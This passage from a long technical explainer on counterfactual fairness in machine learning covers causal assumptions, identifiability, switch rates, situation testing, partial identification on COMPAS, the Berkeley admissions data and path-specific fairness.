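3. Train an ordinary predictor on these rows, using only the drawn values and any recorded variables that the protected attribute does not affect.
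4. For a new person, estimate the background factors in the same way and average the resulting predictions.

The protected attribute and its descendants serve as evidence about the background factors, but the predictor does not use them directly.

The averaging in step 4 can reintroduce a difference between a person's actual and counterfactual scores. Suppose the predictor scores qualified people 1 and unqualified people 0. For the woman without a job, the algorithm reports an average of 0.44. Had she been a man, she would have had a job if qualified and none if not, so the algorithm would have reported 1 or 0. The three-step proof covers predictors that use the background factors themselves. A score averaged over uncertain estimates of those factors is guaranteed to satisfy the definition only if the person's record determines them.

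Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption. Higher levels allow the predictor to use more information but are harder to justify.

| Level | What the predictor uses | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recorded variables that the protected attribute does not affect | Which variables the protected attribute affects |
| 2 | Estimates of hidden factors, such as knowledge | Which hidden factors exist, and how they change the probabilities of the recorded variables |
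| 3 | The part of each recorded variable that its recorded causes do not explain | An exact equation for each variable, for example with an added error term |

Level 1 is the safest, but race and sex affect so much of a person's life that it may leave the predictor with no variables to use.

### Predicting law-school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict first-year grades from undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the entrance test. They believed that race and sex influenced all three, so they could not build a Level 1 predictor.

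For Level 2, they assumed that a student's knowledge is a hidden factor that affects all three results and is independent of race and sex. They estimated each student's knowledge and used it to predict first-year grades. For Level 3, they predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, and kept only the differences between the actual and predicted results. For example, if a student's college average is 3.4 and the average predicted for her race and sex is 3.1, the predictor uses the difference of 0.3.

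They trained the models on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of an error and gives extra weight to large errors.

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| All features except race and sex | 0.894 |
| Level 2, estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3, unexplained differences | 0.918 |

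The two fair models have about 6% and 5% higher error than the model that uses all features. If the researchers' assumptions are right, part of this increase is not a real loss. They measured error against the grades students actually received, which they believed race and sex had affected, so a fair model that leaves out that influence will look less accurate. They also did not include a model that predicts the same grade for everyone, so the comparison does not show how much useful information the fair models keep.

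The researchers then checked whether the two ordinary models were counterfactually fair. They fitted the Level 2 causal model to the data, treated it as true, and generated data for students with their actual race and sex, and again with a different race or sex. They then compared the grades that the two ordinary models predicted. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the model that left out race and sex. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted causal model has only a weak link from sex to college grades and LSAT scores.

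This check assumes that the fitted causal model is correct. If knowledge depends on race, for instance because schools differ in quality, or if something else influences the test scores, the generated students are not the real students' counterfactuals. Kusner and colleagues answer that researchers normally test causal methods on simulated data that fits the methods' assumptions, and that they wanted to see how the algorithm behaves with limited data. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of an algorithm, but it also means the results are weak evidence about discrimination in law schools.

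### Counting decisions that change

Auditors can use the same calculations on a model that someone else has built. For auditors who know only which variables the protected attribute affects, *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) proposes leaving those variables out. In the paper's example, a model gives a married man a 60% chance of getting a loan. To test the model, the auditor changes his marital status to divorced and removes his income and work experience, which marital status affects. The model passes if it again gives 60%.

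This requires no equations, but it works only if the model accepts incomplete files. A different answer is also hard to interpret, since the missing income may have caused it instead of the divorce.

With a full causal model, an auditor can generate a counterfactual for each person in a dataset and count how many decisions change. *The Matrix Reloaded* (Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues, 2024) arranges these counts in a table called a counterfactual confusion matrix. The matrix below is for the earlier case in which the lender approved 60 of 100 women and the effects of how it treated employment gaps and credit-card balances cancelled out.

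| | Would approve her as a man | Would refuse her as a man |
|---|---|---|
| Approved her | 45 | 15 |
| Refused her | 15 | 25 |

The switch rate is the share of all decisions that change, here 30%. The positive switch rate is the share of refusals that become approvals, 15/40, or 37.5%. The negative switch rate is the share of approvals that become refusals, 15/60, or 25%. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) applies the overall switch rate to image classifiers under the name "counterfactual disparity".

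Pinto and colleagues recommend calculating the switch rates separately for each group. When a positive prediction is the favourable one, a high positive switch rate for women suggests bias against them, and a high negative switch rate suggests bias in their favour. The rates don't count score changes that do not cross the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, for example, a woman's score could fall from 90% to 55% without changing the decision, so Pinto and colleagues also measure the typical size of the change in score.

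Valério and colleagues calculated switch rates for three models that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data without using race. They averaged the results over 352 possible causal graphs because nobody knows the right one. Among white defendants predicted not to reoffend, 26.5% to 42.2%, depending on the model, would have received the opposite prediction if they had been Black. Among Black defendants predicted to reoffend, 28.2% to 39.1% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been white.

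Pinto and colleagues generate counterfactuals by matching a person's rank within one group to the same rank in the other, instead of using a structural causal model. A woman whose testosterone level is in the top quarter for women gets a male counterfactual whose level is in the top quarter for men. This is easier than writing a causal model's equations, but it can treat any difference between the groups as an effect of sex. If a lender found its female applicants through a debt-advice charity, their male counterfactuals would have less debt, even though the women's sex did not cause their debt. An analyst who knows this can keep debt unchanged in the counterfactuals.

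### Counterfactual situation testing

A single changed decision may be a quirk of the model. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) checks whether it is part of a pattern by looking at similar people in a dataset of past decisions. Ordinary situation testing compares a woman who complains of discrimination with the women and men whose files are most like hers. Alvarez and Ruggieri choose the women in the same way, but choose the men whose files are most like that of her male counterfactual.

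Let $p_c$ be the refusal rate among the $k$ women nearest to her and $p_t$ the rate among the $k$ men nearest to her counterfactual. The test flags possible discrimination if $\Delta p = p_c - p_t$ is above zero, or above some other limit that the auditor has chosen. The result is statistically significant if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval,

$$\Delta p - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_c(1-p_c) + p_t(1-p_t)}{k}},$$

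is also above that limit. If the bank refused 12 of 15 similar women and 3 of the 15 men, the gap is 0.6 and the lower end is 0.36.

Alvarez and Ruggieri tried this on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The simulation lowered women's salaries and bank balances, and the bank approved anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeded $225,000. One woman earned $35,000, and her male counterfactual earned $50,796 and had a larger balance. His salary plus five times his balance came to only about $120,000, so the bank would have refused her as a man too.

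The table shows how many women each method flagged with $k = 15$. The complainant can also be counted in one group and her counterfactual in the other, which makes 16 people in each.

| Method | Women flagged | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 | 44 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, without the complainant and counterfactual | 288 | 272 |
| Counterfactual situation testing, with both | 420 | 272 |
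| Counterfactual fairness (refused, but approved as a man) | 376 | 241 |

Ordinary situation testing missed most cases because it compared poor women with equally poor men. In the cases that only the counterfactual version flagged, the bank refused on average 92% of women with files similar to the applicant's, 99% of men with similar files, and 5% of men with files similar to her counterfactual. The researchers used the same causal model that had generated the applicants, so the counterfactual version's higher count is not independent evidence that the method works on real data.

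The outcomes of similar applicants can weaken a claim of discrimination. The bank refused one woman but would have approved her as a man, so its decision was counterfactually unfair. But it also refused the 15 women most like her and the 15 men most like her counterfactual. Counting the woman and her counterfactual, the two groups' refusal rates differed by only 1 in 16, which is too small to be statistically significant.

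The method can also flag a decision that is counterfactually fair. Alvarez and Ruggieri explain that this can happen when the bank refuses both the woman and her male counterfactual, but he is close to the cut-off and most of the men around him get loans. In each of the five examples they list, however, the bank approved the male counterfactual and all the men around him. It must have approved the woman too, or the test of counterfactual fairness would have flagged her. In one of these examples, the bank had refused 8 of the 15 women most like her.

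## What the causal model must assume

The analyst needed an equation for income to work out what Bob would have earned as an immigrant. Data can rule out some equations, but many others fit equally well and give different counterfactuals. Even an experiment may not show which one is correct.

### The two-coin example

Let $A$ be a protected attribute and $U$ an unrecorded background factor. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and neither affects the other. A recorded variable $X$ depends on them, and the predictor equals $X$, where 1 means approval. The table compares two possible equations for $X$.

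| $A$ | $U$ | Model 1: $X = U$ | Model 2: $X = 1$ exactly when $U$ and $A$ differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models the predictor approves half the people with $A=0$ and half of those with $A=1$, so an analyst who sees only $A$ and $X$ cannot tell which model produced the data. Even if researchers could assign $A$ at random, they could not tell the models apart, because they would again find a 50% approval rate in each group under either model.

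Yet the models imply different counterfactuals for every individual. The predictor refuses a person with $A=0$ and $U=0$. If $A$ had been 1, the predictor would still refuse this person under model 1 but would approve them under model 2. The predictor is counterfactually fair to everyone under model 1, while under model 2 changing $A$ reverses every decision.

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. The usual way to prove that a quantity is not identifiable, given in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012), is to find two models that satisfy the same assumptions and imply the same data but give different values for the quantity. The two-coin example does this for counterfactual fairness. Emadi (2026) shows in *The Causal Description Gap* that with $m$ such pairs of variables, even the results of every possible experiment on them leave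 $2^m$ different sets of counterfactual answers, or 1,024 for ten pairs.

Nobody can observe the same person with both values of $A$. Loftus and colleagues explain that estimating the average effect of an intervention requires only the distribution of outcomes under each value, which a randomised trial can supply. A claim about an individual also requires knowing how that person's outcome under one value relates to their outcome under the other. Analysts have to assume this relationship, and five assumptions matter most.

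### The direction of the arrows

The analyst in Bob's case assumed that nationality affects income. Income could instead affect nationality, if the country grants citizenship to high earners. In that case, changing Bob's nationality would leave his income at 0.9, and a fraud model that uses only income would be counterfactually fair to him. Either causal direction can produce the same association between nationality and income in the data.

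Observational data can rule out a graph mainly by violating the independences it implies. If $A$ affects $B$ and $B$ affects $C$, with no other arrows, then $A$ and $C$ should be unrelated among people with the same value of $B$. If the data show a relation, the graph is wrong. But reversing both arrows, or making $B$ a cause of both $A$ and $C$, implies the same independence, so more observational data cannot distinguish the three graphs. The order of events often can distinguish them, since an applicant's job cannot have affected where she was born. Without such knowledge, there can be a vast number of graphs to choose from. Valério and colleagues note that ten variables allow about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$.

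An error in the causal graph does the most damage when it hides an effect of the protected attribute. An analyst who believes that sex does not affect job history will treat job history as a safe input and certify as fair a predictor that penalises women for employment gaps they would not have had as men.

### No unmeasured common causes

The causal model must assume that no unrecorded factor influences two of its variables. Suppose family wealth affects both nationality and income, but nationality has no effect on income. The income gap of 0.2 between locals and immigrants then comes entirely from family wealth. An analyst without data on family wealth will attribute the gap to nationality and give Bob a counterfactual income of 0.7 instead of 0.9.

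Data can occasionally expose a mistake. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) develops tests for university admissions. Suppose an analyst claims that an applicant's sex affects admission only through the choice of department, and that sex shares no hidden causes with department or admission. Then for every department $d$,

$$P(\text{applies to } d \text{ and gets in} \mid \text{woman}) + P(\text{applies to } d \text{ and is refused} \mid \text{man}) \le 1,$$

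and the same must hold with the sexes exchanged. The reasoning is that if sex makes no difference within a department, each person has a fixed result there. The women who got in are people whom the department would accept, and the men it refused are people whom it would reject. Nobody can be both, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 100%. If 60% of women applied to one department and got in, while 50% of men applied there and failed, the claim is false.

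The test is weak, however. If no department attracts more than half of the applicants of either sex, the sum can never exceed 1, whatever the university does. A failed test also does not show whether discrimination by the department or a hidden cause was responsible.

### The form of the equations

Bob's income equation adds his background factor $U$, which is 0.2, to the average for his nationality. If the equation for immigrants were instead $0.5 - U$, Bob's income as an immigrant would have been 0.3 rather than 0.7. When $U$ follows a normal distribution centred on zero, both equations give immigrants the same distribution of incomes, so no income data could show which is right.

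Data can rule out other features of an equation. If incomes vary much more among locals than among immigrants, an equation that only shifts everyone's income by 0.2 must be wrong. But Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many structural equations fit any distribution, even one from an experiment. They recommend treating any assumption the data cannot test as a conjecture, open to revision when someone measures a previously hidden variable.

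The reversed equation looks absurd because it makes the richest locals into the poorest immigrants. Ruling out such reversals is the best-known way to make an individual's counterfactual identifiable. The analyst assumes that income rises strictly with a single background factor in both groups, and that this factor is unrelated to nationality. A person's rank then stays the same, so a local at the 90th percentile of local incomes would have been at the 90th percentile of immigrant incomes. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (2026) describes this result for a single numerical outcome and notes that even that case is not identifiable without the assumption. The rank-matching method of Pinto and colleagues depends on the same assumption.

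*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) compares rank preservation to the assumption in epidemiology that there are no "defiers", people whose risk of disease would fall after exposure to something harmful. This is easy to believe for a toxin but less so for sex, since one woman might earn more if she were a man, while another, in a mostly female profession, might earn less.

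With several outcomes at once, such as salary and savings, many models fit the same data but disagree about counterfactuals, even when their equations let the analyst recover everyone's background factors. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person's complete record determines a single counterfactual if the graph is known, every variable is recorded, each equation adds a background factor that is independent of the others, and some technical conditions hold. Real audits seldom meet even the first two requirements.

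### Independent background factors

The last of those conditions is itself an assumption that, for example, the unexplained part of a person's salary is independent of the unexplained part of their savings. It fails if an unrecorded trait such as thrift, or an advantage such as rich parents, affects both, so it overlaps with the assumption of no unmeasured common causes.

Here is how a failure can make a "fair" predictor unfair. Let $A$ be 1 for men and 0 for women, with equal numbers of each. Salary is $A + U_1$ and savings are $0.5 \times \text{salary} + U_2$. The variance of $U_1$ is 1, and the covariance of the two factors is 0.3. An analyst who assumes that they are independent estimates the effect of salary on savings by regression and gets

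$$\frac{0.5 \times 1.25 + 0.3}{1.25} = 0.74$$

instead of 0.5. The analyst then builds the predictor on what salary does not explain, $\text{savings} - 0.74 \times \text{salary}$, in the belief that sex cannot affect it. If a woman had been a man, her salary would have been 1 higher and her savings 0.5 higher, so this quantity would have been 0.24 lower. The predictor's input depends on sex after all.

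In this example, the unexplained part of savings is on average 0.24 lower for men, which is a warning sign. The analyst still could not tell whether the difference came from related background factors or from a direct effect of sex on savings.

The assumption is rarely exactly true, so it is useful to know how much unfairness a violation could cause. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, start from a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the background factors are independent. They then allow the factors to be correlated, up to a limit that the analyst chooses, and search for the correlation that would make the predictor most unfair. They apply this method to the law-school survey and to a survey by Britain's National Health Service, and plot the worst-case unfairness against the limit. The curve starts at zero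 and cannot fall, so the useful information is how fast it rises. If a correlation of 0.1 would produce large differences between people's actual and counterfactual predictions, a claim of fairness is fragile.

The method keeps the graph fixed, and the analyst must judge how strong the hidden correlation could be. *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding* (2023) criticizes the method for covering only hidden causes shared by the other variables, not those that affect the protected attribute, and develops bounds for several kinds of hidden cause. The earlier method would not cover family wealth in Bob's case.

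### No selection into the dataset

A causal model that is correct for the population can still be wrong for the people in a dataset if their inclusion depended on variables in the model. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who stop people of one race more readily to search for drugs. The records cover only people the police stopped, and the police may use those records to justify the same pattern of stops.

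Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and half of each group is qualified. The firm hires every qualified applicant and half of the unqualified men. Its staff table then has 75 men, 67% of them qualified, and 50 women, all of them qualified. Sex and qualifications were unrelated among applicants but are related among staff. An analyst who has only the staff table, and assumes the difference can only be an effect of sex on qualifications, will conclude that some of the women would have been unqualified if they had been men.

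Sex and background would have remained independent in the dataset if the firm had cut women's chances by the same proportion at every level of qualification. In general, they remain independent only if the chance of entering the dataset is one factor for sex multiplied by another for background, and there is no reason to expect prejudice to follow that pattern. To check, the analyst needs information from outside the dataset, such as the list of applicants.

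The usual counterfactual fairness models assume that the protected attribute is unrelated to people's background factors, as if it had been assigned in a randomised trial. That may be reasonable for sex at birth, but datasets hold borrowers, defendants or employees, and a person's sex may have influenced whether they became one. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue that this problem undermines most counterfactual fairness research. They derive a testable constraint from the assumption, and the Adult dataset violates it for sex. Adult includes only people who work, and about two-thirds of them are men.

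Selection also creates a problem that no adjustment can remove. The firm would not have hired an unqualified male employee if he had been a woman, so there is no counterfactual promotion decision to compare with his actual one.

### Bounds in place of a single answer

An analyst who does not want to assume a particular equation can use partial identification, which means calculating every answer that the data allow. The invented lender approved 45 of 100 women and 60% of men. If sex shares no hidden causes with anything else and did not influence who applied, the lender would have approved 60 of the 100 women had they all been men.

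At most 45 of those 60 could be women it actually approved, so at least 15, and possibly all 55, of the women it refused would have been approved as men. That share is therefore between 27% (15/55) and 100%. If we also assume that no approved woman would have been refused as a man, it is exactly 27%. In the two-coin example, the same calculation gives a range of 0 to 100% for the share of decisions that change, so the data don't narrow it at all.

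With more variables and hidden common causes, the bounds are too complicated to work out by hand. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimate them by generating thousands of models that fit the data.

1. A causal discovery algorithm searches for graphs that match the independences in the data. The algorithm they chose allows for unrecorded common causes. The researchers then remove graphs that contradict background knowledge, such as those in which a criminal record affects age.
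2. They replace each unrecorded factor with a variable that has a limited number of states. They prove that this loses nothing. For a factor connected with four yes-or-no variables, $2^4 + 1 = 17$ states are enough to reproduce any such data and any value of the fairness measure.
3. The program assigns each person to a state that could have produced their record, adjusts the equations and the frequency of each state to match, and repeats. Each round yields a complete causal model.
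4. The program calculates the fairness measure in each model and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

On 50,000 simulated records, the ranges contained the true values of all three effects the researchers tested. They then examined Northpointe's COMPAS scores in the Broward County data, counting a score above 5 as high. They discarded the first 2,000 rounds and kept the next 4,000. The table shows how much a person's chance of a high score would have changed, in percentage points.

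| Person | Counterfactual | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30, minor charge, more than two prior offences | Over 30 | +2.9 to +36.7 |
| Under 30, felony charge, more than two prior offences | Over 30 | +1.2 to +25.4 |
| Woman, minor charge, at most two prior offences | Man | +7.9 to +47.4 |
| Woman, felony charge, at most two prior offences | Man | −6.3 to +31.0 |
| Woman, minor charge, more than two prior offences | Man | −35.6 to +6.6 |
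| Woman, felony charge, more than two prior offences | Man | −40.8 to −2.0 |

The intervals are 24 to 42 points wide, and in two of the six, the change could either help or harm. The results for age are also surprising, because in the raw data the rate of high scores is about 20 points lower for defendants over 30 than for younger ones.

Even these wide intervals leave out the most extreme 5% of the models, so they are not guarantees. How many models count as extreme depends partly on the probabilities the program starts with. Suppose a program in the two-coin example treats every share of changed decisions from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Its 95% interval would run from 2.5% to 97.5%, which excludes both models in the table. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest values instead when an auditor wants the worst case.

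Causal discovery produced a graph with no directed path from race to the score. In this model, changing a defendant's race could not change the score, so the score meets Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely to get a high score, and the model's explanation for the whole gap is unrecorded common causes of race and the score. Rho and colleagues do not take this as proof that the algorithm is fair. If the hidden cause is something like a postcode, the algorithm may be using it to treat Black defendants worse.

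### Many graphs instead of one

Valério and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from the same county's records, finding switch rates for race of about a quarter to two-fifths. They audited their own models instead of Northpointe's score, but the difference in assumptions matters more. Race was not an input to their models, so it could affect a prediction only through variables such as prior convictions. If their graphs had no arrows from race, as in Rho and colleagues' analysis, every switch rate for race would have been zero.

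Their method is meant to show how far a verdict depends on the graph. They draw 100 random samples from the training data, with replacement, and run a causal discovery algorithm on each. The algorithm often leaves the direction of some arrows open, so they list every graph consistent with its output. They fit equations to each graph, generate everyone's counterfactual, and calculate the switch rates. The result is the average switch rate across the graphs and an interval that contains 95% of the rates.

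The first test used 1,000 simulated records with a protected attribute $A$ and two other variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The table shows the share of one model's negative predictions that become positive when $A$ changes from 0 to 1.

| What the analyst tells the algorithm | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| $A$ may affect $X_1$ and $X_2$ but not the reverse | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
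| $A$ has no direct effect on $X_2$ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |
| $A$ has no direct effect on $X_1$ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

An analyst who supplied the second statement would report serious unfairness, and one who supplied the fourth would report almost none. Both would give a narrow interval, but at most one of them can be right. The interval measures only how much the estimate varies among graphs consistent with the supplied statement, so it doesn't indicate whether that statement is true.

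On COMPAS, requiring the algorithm to place race, age and sex before all other variables reduced the number of graphs from 1,061 to 352. The intervals became very narrow. For one of the three models, the share of favourable predictions that would have changed if white defendants had been Black was 28.8% at both ends of the interval. Yet uncertainty about which variables race affects rose from 0.26 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 means that every arrow from race is always present or always absent and 1 means that each is equally likely to be present or absent.

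The researchers ran the method on the Adult dataset with ten samples instead of 100. Without background knowledge, it found no discrimination against women, but with great uncertainty. When they specified that sex, race, age and native country come first, it found unfairness to women with high confidence. That confidence does not account for the selection problem that Fawkes and colleagues found in the same dataset.

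The discovery algorithm also assumes that there are no unrecorded common causes and no selection, that the records are independent draws from a distribution of a certain mathematical type, and that each variable, given its direct causes, is unrelated to everything it does not affect. Another assumption is faithfulness, meaning that variables are unrelated in the data only when the graph implies they should be, never because effects cancel out. The second two-coin model violates faithfulness because $A$ affects $X$ but the two are statistically unrelated. A discovery algorithm would find no arrow between them, so a predictor that reverses its decision whenever $A$ changes would count as fair.

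In a related approach, Han and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data to predict a range of counterfactuals, weighted by how plausible each graph is. When two graphs fit equally well, the weights come from the simulations the researchers chose, so this approach also replaces one assumption with another.

### What an analyst should disclose

A reader can judge a counterfactual audit only if the analyst publishes the graph and gives a reason for each arrow. Missing arrows need a reason too, especially those from the protected attribute, because leaving them out can make a predictor fair by assumption. The analyst should say whether each reason comes from the order of events, an experiment, a discovery algorithm or opinion. The analyst should also list the independences implied by the graph that were checked against the data and that the data did not contradict.

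The report should also state the form of the equations and give results under at least one plausible alternative form. It should describe how people entered the dataset, compare the dataset's makeup with that of the source population, and state how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to change the verdict. An interval means little unless the analyst explains whether it covers sampling error, different causal graphs, the middle 95% of possible models, or all possible models.

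An audit of the lender might conclude only that between 15 and 55 of the 55 refused women would have got a loan as men, assuming that sex shares no hidden causes with the other variables and did not affect who applied. The number is exactly 15 if no approved woman would have been refused as a man. Unless all 55 would have got a loan as men, these figures cannot show whether the woman who complained would have.

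## Path-specific fairness, group parity and the cost of causal rules

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male graduate applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell reported in *Science* in 1975 that the gap largely disappeared when they compared men and women who had applied to the same department. Many retellings add that somebody sued the university over the gap, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that a search for the court's opinion found there had never been such a case.

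*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Men who applied | Women who applied | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
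| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Across six departments, UC Berkeley admitted 44.5% of men and 30.4% of women, according to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. Yet four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Just over half of the men applied to departments A or B, which accepted most applicants, while 93% of the women applied to the other four, which rejected most applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

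### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

A simple causal graph of the Berkeley case has arrows from sex to choice of department, from department to admission, and from sex straight to admission. The last arrow is the direct effect of sex, and the route through department is an indirect effect. Part of a gap can also be spurious, meaning that the protected attribute did not cause it. The lender in the earlier example, which recruited women through a debt-advice charity, had a spurious gap. Plečko and Bareinboim's survey *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) divides gaps between groups into these three parts.

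To measure the direct effect, an analyst asks how many of the women would have got in if they had applied to the same departments but the departments had treated them as men. If no hidden factor influences two of the variables, the difference from the women's actual rate is

$$\sum_d \bigl[P(Y=1 \mid \text{man}, d) - P(Y=1 \mid \text{woman}, d)\bigr]\,P(d \mid \text{woman}),$$

where $Y=1$ means admission and $d$ is a department. Applying the men's admission rates to the women's choices gives 30.3%, almost exactly the women's actual rate, so the direct effect is close to zero. Nearly all of the 14-point gap is indirect.

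The answer depends on whose choices of department the analyst uses. Applying the women's admission rates to the men's choices gives 51.5%, 7 points above the men's actual rate, mostly because department A favoured women and many men applied there. Freedman and colleagues weight the departments by total applicants and get 39% for men and 43% for women. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* adds that the direct effect can be zero even when one department favours men and another favours women.

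### What the admissions data cannot settle

Bickel and his colleagues found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees and blamed the gap on society, which steered women towards crowded fields. That conclusion assumes the university was not responsible for the indirect effect. But women may have avoided some departments because those departments advertised in a way that put them off, or had a reputation for treating female students badly. The university may also have given less money, and so fewer places, to the subjects that women preferred. The table would look the same in each case, so someone has to find out why women chose as they did, and then judge whether the reason makes the gap unfair.

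Even the direct effect is uncertain. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that a hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Skill could do the same. Suppose a department has a reputation for hostility to women, so only the more skilled women apply. Of the 100 women who apply, 80 are qualified, compared with 60 of the 100 men. If the department admits every qualified man but only three-quarters of the qualified women, it admits 60% of each sex, and comparing admission rates would not reveal the discrimination.

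*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* allows for hidden factors of this kind. It applies the earlier test, in which two shares of applicants must not add up to more than 100%, to the six largest departments. All of a million simulated sets of admission rates consistent with the data met this condition, and the paper concludes that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable". The test was almost certain to give this result, because no department attracted even a third of the applicants of either sex.

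### Forbidding some paths and permitting others

If choice of department is an acceptable reason for a gap, a fairness rule should forbid only the direct effect. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) lets the analyst name "resolving" variables, whose dependence on the protected attribute is acceptable. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path from the protected attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) and Chiappa (2019) instead measure the effect along the forbidden paths and train a predictor that removes it.

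Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, give a general definition of path-specific fairness. Let $\Pi$ be the set of forbidden paths. For each person, the analyst changes the protected attribute to $a'$ along those paths only, and leaves it as it was along all others. The rule requires

$$E[\hat{Y}_{\Pi, a'} \mid W] = E[\hat{Y} \mid W],$$

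where $W$ is the set of characteristics that define who counts as similar. If $\Pi$ contains every path and $W$ is the person's whole record, this is ordinary counterfactual fairness for yes-or-no decisions. Some versions, including Nabi and Shpitser's, use less than the whole record, so an unfair advantage for one person can offset an unfair disadvantage for another.

A small example, based on the college admissions graph that Nilforoshan and colleagues use, shows how the two rules can disagree. Race affects educational opportunities $E$, which affect both preparation for college $M$ and an admissions test score $T$:

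$$E = 10A + U_E, \qquad M = E + U_M, \qquad T = M + 0.5E + U_T.$$

$A$ is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other. The term $0.5E$ stands for test coaching, which raises scores without preparing anyone for college. The college accepts that race influences its ranking through preparation, but requires the combined effect of the other two routes, coaching and any direct use of race, to be zero.

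An applicant from the disadvantaged group has $E = 50$, $M = 50$ and $T = 75$. If she had belonged to the other group, her opportunities and preparation would both have been 60, and her score 90. If race changed only the coaching she received, her preparation would still be 50 and her score would be 80. The table shows how these changes would affect the results of three ways of ranking applicants.

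| Ranking by | Change along all paths | Change along forbidden paths | Counterfactually fair? | Path-specifically fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ | +15 | +5 | No | No |
| $T - 5A$ | +10 | 0 | No | Yes |
| $T - 15A$ | 0 | −10 | Yes | No |

The last ranking satisfies counterfactual fairness but breaks the path-specific rule, so counterfactual fairness is not simply a stricter version of that rule. To bring the total effect of race to zero, the college has to use race directly to offset a difference in preparation that it had decided to accept.

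Effects can also cancel out and hide discrimination. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses an example from Plečko and Bareinboim in which performance at work is $X = -A + U_X$ and salary is $Y = A + X + U_Y$, where $A$ is sex. Changing $A$ from 0 to 1 lowers a person's performance by 1, but the employer pays people with $A = 1$ one unit more for the same performance. The total effect of sex on salary is therefore zero, so the salaries pass a test of the total effect despite the unequal pay.

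Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, replies that the definition was meant for building predictors, not for judging salaries an employer has already set, and that anyone who considers performance a fair basis for pay can use a path-specific version. He is right about the original purpose, but Alvarez and Ruggieri, for example, use the same idea to look for discrimination in past bank decisions. An auditor who does that could miss a case like this one.

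### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Under the simple Berkeley graph, the 1973 admissions would violate full counterfactual fairness even if every department had been impartial, because sex affected admission through the choice of department. They would also violate demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are equivalent in general.

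They first show that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. For men and women, the argument goes like this:

1. Counterfactual fairness means that women's predictions have the same distribution as they would have had if those women had been men.
2. If sex is unrelated to people's background factors, those women, as men, would have had the same mix of predictions as the actual men.
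3. Women's and men's actual predictions therefore have the same distribution.

Both sides accept this when the assumption in step 2 holds. Kusner and colleagues included a related result in an appendix to their original paper. The assumption fails for the lender that recruited through a charity and a payroll scheme. Its decisions were counterfactually fair even though its approval rates were unequal. Silva adds that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to demographic parity.

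The dispute is about the converse. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and declare its output to be the person's background factor. They then define a new predictor that returns that factor. Changing someone's sex does not change their background factors, so the new predictor's output stays the same, which makes it counterfactually fair.

Silva objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it one. He gives the example of a predictor that measures how far a person is from their own group's average, in standard deviations:

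$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

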